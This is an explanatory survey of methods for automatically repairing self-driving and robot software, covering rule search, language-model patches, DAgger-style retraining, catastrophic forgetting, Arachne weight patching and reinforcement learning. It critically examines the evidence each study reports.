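Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested ARIEL on two systems that they had developed with an industrial partner, each with 204 rules. One system failed four of the nine test scenes that the partner's developers had written for it, and the other failed two of its seven. ARIEL ran 20 times on each system and always found rules that passed every scene. On a laptop, the search took an average of five hours for one system and 11 for the other.

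Running all the scenes took 20 minutes for one system and 30 for the other. An average search therefore had time for only about 15 or 22 complete trials, or somewhat more because a scene ends as soon as the car fails it. That is very few for 204 rules. A simpler program that made several random changes at a time repaired everything in 12 of 20 runs on one system and 5 of 20 on the other, with a limit of 16 hours. Genetic programming, the method behind GenProg, never repaired everything, because it tests a whole group of candidates in each round and completed at most two rounds.

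In one failure, the car followed a faster car past a speed limit sign and kept speeding. ARIEL moved the traffic sign rule above the cruise control rule and made it apply further from the sign. An engineer can read that repair and see why it should work.

ARIEL's success rate was perfect, but it was measured only on the scenes used in the search. The researchers didn't test the repaired systems on new scenes, so they could have missed a threshold that worked only by luck, like the one in the example. They showed two repairs for each failure to the partner's lead engineers, who called them valid and understandable. But the engineers also said that nobody can work out the effects of changing thresholds and rule order without automated help, so their approval is weaker evidence.

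The engineers nearly always suggested adding a rule, which ARIEL can't do. They came to agree that changing existing rules is better where it works, because a long list is hard to maintain. But they would have to write any missing rule themselves. For example, reordering the rules won't make the car stop for a school bus if none of them mentions school buses.

### Asking a language model to improve a planner

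A language model can write new code, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of edits. An early example is *DrPlanner* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses GPT-4 Turbo to repair a planner that assembles a path from short, precomputed movements. The planner uses a formula to estimate how promising each unfinished path is. The model can rewrite this formula and choose a different set of movements.

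DrPlanner shows the model the formula's code, a written explanation of it, some helper functions, and a few examples of repairs. It also gives the model the cost of the path the planner chose and a target cost. The cost rises with hard acceleration and braking, sharp steering and straying from the lane. After each attempt, DrPlanner runs the new planner and returns the new cost or any error message to the model.

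In one test, the car received a penalty score of 4,607, nearly all of it for braking hard at a junction. The model's first rewrite lowered the score to 753, the second caused an error, and the third lowered it to 4.65, still well above the target of 0.16.

Lin and colleagues then tested DrPlanner on 50 versions of the planner. It succeeded 68% of the time with one attempt, and 98% of the time at least one of ten attempts succeeded. But any fall in cost counted as a success, even from 4,607 to 4,606, so the average reduction of 54.5% is more informative. Every test also used the same 3.3 seconds at the same junction, and the planners performed badly but had no bugs in the usual sense.

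The success rate was zero without the examples of repairs. One example showed how to add a penalty for acceleration to a formula that lacked one, and the model made the same change in the junction test, so people had supplied much of the fix. Newer models may need less help.

### What eight cents pays for

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) makes repairs at a cost of eight cents per violation, according to its full title. The system, from researchers who also worked on REDriver, adds rules in a small language that change the planner's settings in certain conditions, without editing Apollo's code. For example, a rule might make the car cruise through a junction at 30 km/h if the light is green and there is an obstacle within 20 metres.

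FixDrive finds the moment when the car broke a traffic rule and an earlier moment when it came close. It then gives GPT-4 Turbo a picture of Apollo's display at each moment, along with the wording of the traffic rule, the weather and the planner's normal settings. The model has to answer in a format that always produces a valid rule, though not necessarily a useful one.

Sun and colleagues tested FixDrive on eight simulated scenes in which Apollo usually or always failed, including collisions, running a red light and getting stuck behind a stationary vehicle. They generated 20 repairs for each scene and ran the scene again with each repair. Overall, 82 of the 160 repairs worked, and the share that worked ranged from 15% to 100% depending on the scene. They also report that repaired cars passed 100% of their runs, but that figure covers only repairs that had already worked.

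One query to the model costs eight cents. In the hardest scene, where 15% of the repairs worked, FixDrive would need nearly seven queries on average to get one that works, or about 51 cents. The simulations that separate good repairs from bad ones and the engineers' time, which this price doesn't include, probably cost more.

The success rate also depends on how close the earlier picture is to the violation. Sun and colleagues tried seven settings, and only one produced a working repair in all eight scenes within ten queries. They used that setting for the main results on the same eight scenes, so FixDrive might do worse on new scenes.

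A regression test applied all 22 different repairs to Apollo's 269 official test scenes, which cover ordinary city driving. Apollo finished 244 scenes without the repairs and 253 with them, including every scene it had finished before. Accidents fell from nine to eight. This is much better evidence than a rerun of the failed scenes, although ordinary scenes may not include the rare situations in which a new rule does harm.

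Like ROCAS's changes to settings, a repair can prevent a crash without removing the fault that caused it. In one scene, Apollo turned at a green light and hit a vehicle going straight on, because it had predicted that the vehicle wouldn't get in its way. FixDrive's repair made the car keep more distance whenever a vehicle ahead was within 10 metres. It also made the car stop further back at red lights, which was unrelated to the accident. The car no longer crashed, but Apollo would still make the same wrong prediction.

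### What people supplied

Each of these systems worked within limits that people had set:

| System | Requirement | Scenes used to judge repairs | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIEL | Five safety requirements with scoring formulas | Nine for one system, seven for the other | Thresholds, operators and order of existing rules |
| DrPlanner | A cost formula and a target cost | One junction | One formula and the choice of short movements |
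| FixDrive | Traffic laws written as formulas, and rules against colliding or getting stuck | Eight that Apollo failed | New rules that change the planner's settings |

The software proposed and tested changes, which can take people a long time, but it didn't decide what good driving was. Limiting what the software can change makes a repair easier to check, since an engineer can read a FixDrive rule in a few seconds, but it also excludes many repairs. For example, FixDrive could write a rule about a school bus's flashing lights only if Apollo recognised the lights and someone had added them to the rule language as a condition.

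### Coding agents in 2026

A coding agent has much more freedom. It can read a large body of code, edit files, run tests and try again. Researchers don't appear to have published a controlled test of such agents repairing Apollo, Autoware or any other car's driving software. High scores on general coding benchmarks are no substitute for one, because those benchmarks mostly judge a repair by the tests that came with the code, and robot software often has no such tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a collection of bugs from seven robot systems in which only 15 of 156 fixed runtime bugs came with a test.

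The closest evidence comes from small mobile robots. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) gave three leading models one attempt at repairing each of 33 real faults in Nav2, an open-source navigation system. The models received the full text of every file that needed changing. They repaired between 24% and 36% of the faults, judged by how the robot then drove in a simulator. The repair rate was 67% when the test checked only whether the program kept running, but 22% when it checked what the robot did.

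Dan (2026) reports a very different result in *RoboDx*. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired a simulated robot well enough to pass hidden driving tests in 98 of 100 tasks. But Dan planted the faults as small edits, and the agent could run the simulator while it worked. Tuzikov's models had one attempt at real faults and couldn't experiment. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show how much the models differ. Neither study shows how well an agent would repair a car's software, which is far larger and has to deal with human drivers.

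### Why a patch that passes can still be wrong

The more patches a program tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one will pass all the tests. Suppose each wrong patch independently has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. If the program tries 50 wrong patches, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$. A faster search or a cheaper model allows more attempts, so the tests have to become stricter.

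The tests may also record too little. For 11 of the faults, Tuzikov wrote a fake patch that hid the failure without repairing the fault, and the benchmark accepted all 11. One fault made the software divide by zero if an operator set a certain value to zero. The correct repair replaces the zero with a safe value. The fake patch reports that it has accepted the new setting, then stores it in a variable that no other code uses. The robot drives the same way with either patch, but with the fake one the operator can no longer change the setting.

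If $\sigma$ is everything that happens inside the software and $\pi(\sigma)$ is the part that the test records, no pass mark can separate a fake from a correct repair when

$$\pi(\sigma_{\text{fake}})=\pi(\sigma_{\text{correct}})$$

A better statistical comparison of the same recordings rejected four of the 11 fake repairs without rejecting any of five correct ones. A looser cut-off rejected seven fake repairs but also one correct one. Engineers would have to record more of what happens inside the software to catch the rest.

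Some faults go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. In an example from Dan, a robot steered back towards its route too weakly and lacked a limit on its speed while turning. Opus 5.5 corrected the steering but did not add the limit. The robot still passed all 21 hidden driving tests, because with good steering it turned quickly enough not to need the limit. Of the agent's 49 passing repairs to robots with two faults, only 17 removed both.

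That figure slightly understates the agent's performance. More than half of the faults it left in place were numbers whose correct values weren't in the documentation, and its instructions asked for minimal fixes. Where the documentation described the correct form of the hidden faults, the agent removed both faults in 14 of 19 passing repairs. Still, speed limits, timeouts and emergency stops often have no effect on a normal drive, so a car could pass thousands of ordinary tests with one of them missing.

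Testing a repair on variations of the original failure makes overfitting harder. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose changes to the road users, routes and weather while keeping the cause of the failure the same. People then help check that the cause has not changed.

Testing more scenes won't help if the requirement is wrong. If engineers judge every test by a rule that covers only school buses in the car's own lane, a patch that makes the car stop for a school bus facing the other way may even fail the tests, because the stop would count as unjustified.

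## Retraining a learned driver on its failures

A trained network has no rule to edit, so engineers usually repair it by retraining it on better examples. A person or program has to choose the examples and decide what the car should have done in each. The retraining also has to leave the rest of the car's driving intact.

### Why copying good drivers isn't enough

Learned drivers usually start with imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human driving. The recordings might show careful people stopping well short of a school bus, but they are unlikely to show what to do after braking too late, because careful people rarely do. A small error can therefore take the network into a situation that its training data doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another error and move even further from what it has learned.

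Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly such errors can add up. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a drive, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the network decides differently from the expert in situations that the expert encounters. If a bad decision costs at most 1, the network's expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

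$$T^2\epsilon$$

If a network departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions, about one in ten drives of 1,000 decisions (100 seconds at ten decisions a second) will contain an error. If the car never recovers, an error at a random moment spoils the rest of the drive, which is 500 decisions on average. The expected number of spoiled decisions per drive is therefore a tenth of 500, or 50, which is the same order of magnitude as the 100 that the formula gives. Doubling the length of the drive makes an error about twice as likely and leaves twice as much driving for it to spoil, so the expected number of spoiled decisions roughly quadruples.

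This is a worst case, and a real car that drifts 10 centimetres to the left will often drift back. But Ross and colleagues cite examples in which the cost does grow with the square of $T$, so a better proof can't rule out that growth.

### Asking an expert about the car's own mistakes

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the network on the expert's driving.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
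3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train the network again, and return to step 2.

The training data now includes the situation where the car braked too late beside the bus, along with what the expert would have done there. Under certain conditions, the extra cost grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert drives the rest of the way. If the expert can recover from any error within a few decisions, $u$ is a small constant. Leaving out $u$, the extra cost for the same drive is $T\epsilon=0.1$, compared with 100 under plain imitation.

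The gap is smaller in practice than these two numbers suggest. Some errors, such as hitting a pedestrian, cannot be recovered from. In the worst case, $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, and DAgger loses its advantage. DAgger's $\epsilon$ is also the error rate in situations that the network itself gets into, which are probably harder to learn than those the expert gets into. The guarantee also requires more training rounds for longer drives.

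More important for self-correction, DAgger still needs someone to supply the right action. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, where a person can easily label a lot of driving. In real traffic, getting expert answers for every situation a network might reach is "often prohibitively expensive", according to *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If the expert is wrong, each round of DAgger would reinforce the mistake.

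### How Tesla and Waymo retrain

In Tesla's data loop of 2019 to 2021, annotators labelled the clips that engineers had collected from customers' cars. Customers also supplied examples of good driving just by driving.

A clip of a person driving shows situations that the person got into, so training on it is plain imitation. A clip in which the driver takes over from Autopilot is more like DAgger, because the software created the situation and a person corrected it. Gong and colleagues mention a variant called HG-DAgger that learns from human interventions. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so it can't collect such corrections during a normal trip.

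Tesla's loop from those years is now partly out of date. Many of the labels identified what was in the picture, such as a stopped bus. Tesla has since moved to end-to-end driving, where the training data must also include the path the car should take, and a correct label on a bus doesn't specify where the car should stop.

Waymo used to depend heavily on recordings of people driving, but its driverless miles now far exceed its manual ones. The driverless miles include situations that the software itself got into, which are the data needed for DAgger's second step. Waymo feeds them into what it calls its outer learning loop, the repair loop that runs from the Critic's flag through retraining and simulation to a safety review. If a car passes a stopped school bus, Waymo generates a better version of the event, presumably one in which the car stops, and trains the Driver on it.

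Waymo uses the generated behaviour in place of the expert's answer but doesn't explain how it produces that behaviour. It may come from the "teacher" version of the Driver, which probably drives better than the smaller "student" in the car. If so, retraining would correct errors the student makes because it is small, but not errors the teacher makes too, such as ignoring a bus on the far side of the road. Waymo also doesn't publish how many flagged failures the retraining removes, how many new ones it causes, or how much of the work people do before the final review.

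### Generating new videos of a failure

The research system CorrectAD offers a more detailed view of such a loop. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, some of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, wanted to automate a process in which product managers study failures and order new training data. They say that this often takes weeks and thousands of dollars for each kind of scene. CorrectAD works as follows:

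1. It runs an end-to-end planner on recorded scenes. A scene counts as a failure if the planned path hits a vehicle, a pedestrian or a barrier within the next few seconds.
2. GPT-4o receives the images from six cameras, with the planned path drawn on them. It decides whether the cause lies in the foreground, the background or the weather, and then names the specific factor.
3. A language model turns the diagnosis into a request for data, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings.
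4. CorrectAD finds training scenes that match the request and takes their layouts, meaning the positions of the road and of everything on it.
5. A video generator called DriveSora produces new six-camera videos that follow those layouts.
6. The planner trains on the old and new data together, and the process starts again.

The layouts come from real drives, so the recorded human path can presumably serve as the right answer. This saves a lot of labelling but limits what the planner can learn. DriveSora can show the same street at dusk or in rain, but if no recorded driver stopped for a school bus, no layout includes the right answer for that situation. The human paths also don't show how to recover from a bad position, the problem DAgger was meant to solve.

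People also supplied the categories for the diagnosis. Experts studied 27 failures, wrote ten explanations for each and voted for the best three. GPT-4o extracted keywords from these, and a clustering program sorted the keywords into the three groups. The groups describe what was in the picture, so they don't cover failures where the planner detected everything correctly but braked too late.

One of the published examples raises doubts about the diagnoses. The experts, CorrectAD and a plain GPT-4o query all gave a slippery road as the cause of a collision in the rain. But no car ever followed the planned path, which existed only on a recording, so no tyres could have slipped. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the diagnoses matched the experts' wording, and CorrectAD did better than the plain query. That measures agreement with the experts, whose diagnosis in this example can't be right.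 The retraining may still have helped, since the wrong diagnosis would lead to a sensible request for more rainy scenes.

### What CorrectAD's correction rates measure

Ma and colleagues report in the published abstract that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and 49.8% on a larger collection of their own. They also report that collision rates fell by 39% and 27%, respectively.

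The 39% reduction is for a planner called UniAD, whose average collision rate on the nuScenes validation scenes fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. For VAD, another end-to-end planner, the rate fell only about 9%, from 0.22% to 0.20%. The choice of scenes seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues trained UniAD on generated videos without first diagnosing its failures, its collision rate was still 0.31%, and when they duplicated random training scenes instead, it was 0.35%.

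The correction rates are harder to accept. Ma and colleagues published counts for UniAD over three rounds of retraining, and the number of failures fixed in each round follows from them:

| Round | Fixed in this round | Still failing | New failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The total fell by 36% over the three rounds. The 62.5% figure looks like a mistake, because it matches the share of failures that the last round did *not* fix (10 out of 16). The success rate for that round would then be 37.5%.

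Ma and colleagues give no counts to support the 49.8%. Their results for the larger collection don't include a collision rate, but they show that the average distance between the planned path and the human's fell from 0.85 to 0.62 metres, a drop of 27%. The claimed 27% fall in collisions may therefore be this fall in distance.

Both collections consist of recordings, so these were open-loop tests, in which the car starts each new moment where the human driver was, whatever the planner chose before. Such a test can't detect the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described. Ma and colleagues label one further test closed-loop, in which the score rose from 83.8 to 84.7. But the developers of the benchmark, NAVSIM, call it non-reactive, meaning that the other traffic doesn't respond to the car. Ma and colleagues used a true closed-loop simulator only to illustrate a few examples.

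CorrectAD still usefully demonstrates that software can handle every step from a failure to a retrained network, and that the network can improve. The evidence supports a modest improvement on recordings, well short of the claimed rates.

### Choosing from existing scenes

Generating video may be unnecessary if the right examples already exist. AIDE, an earlier system for detecting new kinds of objects, searches existing recordings and automatically labels the relevant ones. For comparison, Ma and colleagues built their own version of AIDE for planning. It lowered UniAD's collision rate only to 0.28% and left VAD's at 0.22%, but these results may understate AIDE's potential because it wasn't designed for planning.

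*From Failures to Fixes* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with a system called SERA, tested in closed-loop simulation. A language model reads logs of failed drives, which record errors such as running a red light, and summarises the patterns. SERA then looks for matching scenes in a bank of 1,000 clips, each with a written description. The language model reviews the selection, replaces redundant scenes and adds missing ones. The driving network then trains briefly on the revised selection.

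The table shows the share of 220 short routes that three driving networks completed without a serious violation.

| Network | Before retraining | Random scenes | Matching scenes | Matching scenes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 8.12% | 6.85% | 7.52% | 9.58% |
| VAD | 8.51% | 7.10% | 7.90% | 9.89% |
| TCP | 22.34% | 20.00% | 21.20% | 23.92% |

After the repair, UniAD succeeded on about three more routes out of 220. It had succeeded on only about 18 before, so chance alone could produce a change of that size, although all three networks improved, which makes a real effect more likely. UniAD still failed on nine routes out of ten.

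Xia and colleagues point out that matching scenes work better than random ones, but the middle columns show that the networks drove worse after retraining on either. Even training on scenes that resemble the failures can therefore do harm, and here it helped only when the language model reviewed the selection.

### Replacing the expert with a formula

Gong and colleagues try to do without both the expert and a bank of good examples. Their method, R²LPL, retrains a planner that chooses among 4,096 stored paths, each four seconds long. It runs the planner through simulated scenes based on real recordings and checks for collisions, departures from the road, near misses, and disagreements with the recorded human, such as driving on where the human waited.

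The wrong decision usually comes before the crash, so the program looks as far back as four seconds. At each moment in that period, it scores up to 1,024 of the stored paths for safety, staying on the road, following the route, progress and comfort. The best paths become the training answers. If none is acceptable, the crash was already unavoidable with the stored paths, and the program discards that moment so that the planner doesn't learn from a situation with no right answer.

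The human recording counts for less as the car moves away from it. While the car is within a metre of where the human was, at a similar speed and heading, similarity to the human's path makes up 80% of the score. Further away it makes up 5%, and beyond five metres it doesn't count at all. This is sensible, because a path that was right for the human may lead through a parked van if the car starts from somewhere else. It also means that written rules decide the most serious cases. If the human stopped for a school bus and the planner drove on, the human's stop would shape the answer only for the first few metres. After that, nothing in the five scores would favour stopping, since none of them covers school buses. (This is an inference from the method.)

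On 272 difficult scenes, five rounds of retraining raised the planner's overall score from 60.67 to 83.51 out of 100, compared with 85.96 for a replay of the human's own driving. The first round made the car much safer but too cautious, raising its collision score from 75.55 to 91.36 while lowering its progress score from 94.81 to 74.68. By the fifth round, the progress score had recovered to 91.80 and the collision score had reached 93.20.

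These are large gains in closed-loop driving, but Gong and colleagues retrained the planner on the same 272 scenes they used to score it. To check whether it had simply memorised the scenes, they trained it on the human recordings of them, which raised the score only to 60.79. That rules out simple memorisation, but the planner could still have learned corrections that work only in these scenes. When the other cars reacted to it instead of following their recordings, its score rose from 65.25 to 78.38 without further training, so the corrections still work after at least some change in the traffic. The results are good evidence that R²LPL can repair failures engineers already know about, but weaker evidence that the car will do better on unfamiliar streets.

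### When new lessons erase old ones

A network can lose an old skill while it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the new examples all show school buses, nothing in the training prevents changes to the weights that let the car drive normally past a delivery van. SERA's random scenes may have caused this kind of forgetting.

CorrectAD's counts show the same problem. In the first round, it fixed four failures and caused one. In the third, it fixed six and caused four new ones, all in scenes UniAD had handled correctly one round earlier. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but if new failures kept growing faster than fixes, the loop would soon cause as many failures as it fixed.

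Gong and colleagues measured the effect more directly by retraining the same planner in different ways. All versions started at 60.67.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections that steer back to the human's path | 66.36 | 67.34 | 66.62 | 65.57 | 63.58 |
| R²LPL's new corrections only | 71.29 | 75.37 | 76.12 | 79.51 | 76.17 |
| R²LPL's new corrections with old ones mixed in | 71.64 | 78.63 | 80.70 | 83.00 | 83.52 |

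Mixing in old corrections makes little difference after one round, when there is almost nothing to forget, but by the fifth round it improves the score by more than seven points. A company that tested only its first repair would therefore miss most of the problem. Gong and colleagues report a single score for each round, so part of the sudden drop from 79.51 to 76.17 may be due to chance, but the gap between training with and without old corrections had existed since the second round.

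The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to train on all the old data every time, as DAgger does, but this takes more time and computing power as the data grows. R²LPL instead keeps a limited selection of old examples and mixes them with the new ones, a method called replay. Its memory holds 4,096 examples, spread across types of scene and types of failure so that one common failure can't fill it. Within each type, R²LPL favours examples that were dangerous or hard for the planner to learn.

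The training then minimises a sum of four errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}+0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{response}}+0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$$

The first two terms are the errors on new and stored corrections. The third measures how far the planner's scores for the paths in a stored example have moved from the scores recorded with it. This term helps preserve the planner's low ratings for bad paths as well as the right answer. The last term is the error on ordinary human driving. Dropping it lowered the final score only from 83.52 to 82.64, so most of the protection against forgetting came from the stored corrections and scores.

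Other remedies restrict how training changes the weights. Engineers can penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, or reserve separate weights for each new skill. These methods need less stored data, but a network that can't change its old weights much may also struggle to learn the correction.

Replay protects only what is in the memory. If R²LPL's 4,096 examples included no parked fire engines, the planner could forget how to pass one without any of the four errors rising noticeably. Engineers would find out only if they tested the planner on one.

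### Changing a few weights directly

If retraining disturbs too much, engineers could try to change only the weights behind one error. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, built Arachne, a program that does this for image classifiers. It searches only the weights leading into the network's last layer for those that strongly affect both the error and the network's output for the misclassified images. It then tries many sets of new values at once, moving each set step by step towards the best ones found so far.

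Arachne judges each set of values by

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{N_{\text{patched}}+1}{\text{Loss}(I_{\text{neg}})+1}+\frac{N_{\text{intact}}+1}{\text{Loss}(I_{\text{pos}})+1}$$

where $N_{\text{patched}}$ counts the misclassified images that are now right, and $N_{\text{intact}}$ counts the correctly classified images that are still right. The two losses, measured on the same two groups of images, reward changes that are too small to alter the counts.

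The balance between repair and damage depends on how many correct images the engineers include. Suppose there are 20 misclassified images and 200 correct ones. One patch repairs all 20 but causes errors on 30 of the correct images, while another repairs 12 and causes two errors. Ignoring the losses, the first scores 21 + 171 = 192 and the second 13 + 199 = 212, so Arachne selects the second. With only 20 correct images, the first patch might cause three errors and the second none. The scores would then be 21 + 18 = 39 and 13 + 21 = 34, so Arachne would select the first patch even though it does more damage.

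On a standard set of small photographs, Arachne reduced the network's most frequent type of mistake by 27.5% without extra training data, and it disturbed other answers less than retraining did. Sohn and colleagues also tested Arachne on a traffic sign classifier, but not on a network that drives. A later method, *NeuRecover* (2022), also uses the network's training history to limit the new errors that a repair introduces.

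Patching the last layer is meant as a stopgap until engineers can retrain the network properly, which seems the right aim for a car. The patch only changes how the network combines signals from earlier layers. It could make the car stop for a school bus's stop arm if those layers respond to the arm but the network gives that signal too little weight. If they don't respond to it, no change to the last layer will help.

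## Reinforcement learning in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the driving software tries different actions in a simulator, and a formula or a trained model scores the results. Training then makes the actions that led to better outcomes more likely. Unlike retraining on corrected examples, this method doesn't require a right answer for every failure. People still have to decide what the score should reward, such as what counts as a good merge.

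### How a reward changes behaviour

The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over possible drives under that policy. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.92$, a collision ten steps ahead counts 43% as much as an immediate one. Later rewards must still be included because a car that approaches a merge too fast may not hit anything until seconds later.

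Suppose a car is merging next to another vehicle and has three options. The values below are invented, and each is the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow the action.

| Action | Reward | Probability before | Reward minus average | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed (collision) | −10 | 60% | −5.1 | 36% |
| Brake and let the other vehicle pass | 2 | 30% | 6.9 | 50% |
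| Speed up slightly and merge | 5 | 10% | 9.9 | 14% |

The average reward $\bar R$ under the old probabilities is −4.9. The program stores a preference $h_a$ for each action, and a higher preference means a higher probability. One update changes each preference by

$$\Delta h_a=\eta\,\pi(a)\,(R_a-\bar R)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2, the preference for keeping the same speed falls by 0.61, while the preference for braking rises by 0.41 and that for speeding up by 0.20. The last column shows each old probability multiplied by $e^{\Delta h_a}$, then rescaled so that they add up to 100%.

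The probability of braking rises the most, although speeding up has a higher reward, because the car currently brakes three times as often as it speeds up. In later updates, once the car rarely keeps the same speed, the average reward rises above braking's reward of 2, so braking becomes less likely. The car first collides, then learns to brake, and finally learns to speed up and merge, as in Waabi's lane-merge example.

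A real program can't calculate these averages exactly. It estimates them from simulated drives, often many millions of them.

### Adding a reward to imitation

An early large experiment came mainly from Waymo. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to do two things at once:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

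The second term is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the action $a$ that a human took in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The policy learns ordinary driving from human recordings, while the reward matters most in situations that the recordings hardly cover. The reward deducted points when the car came within a metre of another vehicle, and when it came within a metre of the road's edge or crossed it.

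The researchers used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model estimated how likely each scene was to lead to a collision or near miss. The table shows results after training on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure means the car collided with something or left the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance relative to the human |
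|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it had no advantage over that method. It also covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more cautiously.

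The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined policy, and in 15 of them a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls such crashes "ghost" collisions. Training on these crashes could teach a car to avoid drivers who never brake.

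### Self-play

In self-play, one policy controls all the moving traffic, so every road user can react. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, which produces harder situations without anyone designing them.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at a very large scale at Apple. Their simulator, Gigaflow, simulated 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years, of driving in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. They estimate the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

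Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians shared each simulated world. The reward depended on reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each road user had its own random weights for these goals, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. The policy received only the weights of the road user it was controlling, so it had to learn to deal with unpredictable behaviour from the others.

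In a test where an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one, cars from the far lane merged unreliably after about 3 million kilometres of training and reliably after 90 million. The finished policy beat the previous best on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Its developers judged that only five of the collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

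The policy reportedly averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for US drivers. This is weak evidence of how it would perform on real roads, because every other car in the test ran the same policy with its weights set for safety. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any onboard sensors could supply this data.

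In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results, aiming to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a map with 436 kilometres of the city's lanes, using networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Their two policies scored 30 and 29 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow's scored 93. They concluded that their policies still crash and leave the road too often for real traffic.

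### End-to-end drivers

An end-to-end system has to learn from images, which take far more computing power to simulate than positions do. According to *LaWanle* (2026), most methods that refine an end-to-end system after its initial training therefore still use recorded situations, even when they add a reward. These methods score the system's planned path but never put the system in the situations that path would lead to.

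In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm ran the full loop with a vision-language driving model. They first trained the model by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to teach a small added network to correct the planned path and speed. The reward was based on how much of the route the car completed, reduced for minor violations. Colliding or running a red light reduced the reward further and ended the drive. Training took six days with 64 copies of the CARLA simulator running in parallel.

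On 36 demanding routes of one to two kilometres, the imitation-trained driver succeeded on none, and reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 25%, or nine routes. On 220 much shorter routes, the new driver succeeded on 69.5%, compared with 67.3% for a similar driver trained only by imitation and 69.1% for the best earlier system. The gain may have been larger on the longer routes because errors compound there.

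Shi and colleagues froze the parts of the network that process images and language to save computing power, so this training couldn't help the car recognise a stop arm that those parts had missed. Arachne's patches to a network's last layer have the same limit. *LaWanle* also leaves out CARLA benchmarks because the simulator's game-like images and few scripted scenes allow software to overfit. *PerlAD* (2026) does its trial and error without rendered images, and reports a driving score 10.29% above the previous end-to-end reinforcement learning method.

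*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to create the expert that DAgger needs. A "teacher" that is given exact positions learns to drive through self-play. A "student" then drives every car in a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes, and learns the path the teacher would take from each situation. Finally, the researchers adapt the student's image processing to real camera images.

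In HUGSIM, a realistic simulator, the method roughly matched training on human driving without needing any human paths. The student scored 38.5, while the best comparable driver, which had learned from human paths, scored 38.1. On the most extreme scenes, however, the student scored 21.6 and another driver trained on human paths scored 32.5.

### Tests on real vehicles

Lu's, Cusumano-Towner's and Sisask's teams all worked in simulation, and Shi's and Rowe's teams got their results from simulators and recorded drives. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also uses simulation to measure the gains from its reinforcement learning.

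Software trained on its own simulated driving runs in real cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes steering software of this kind for openpilot, a driver-assistance product. But human driving supplied the right answers during training, so the software didn't learn from a reward. *Lao Siji* (2026) notes that openpilot's model can keep its lane and follow another vehicle but can't turn at junctions.

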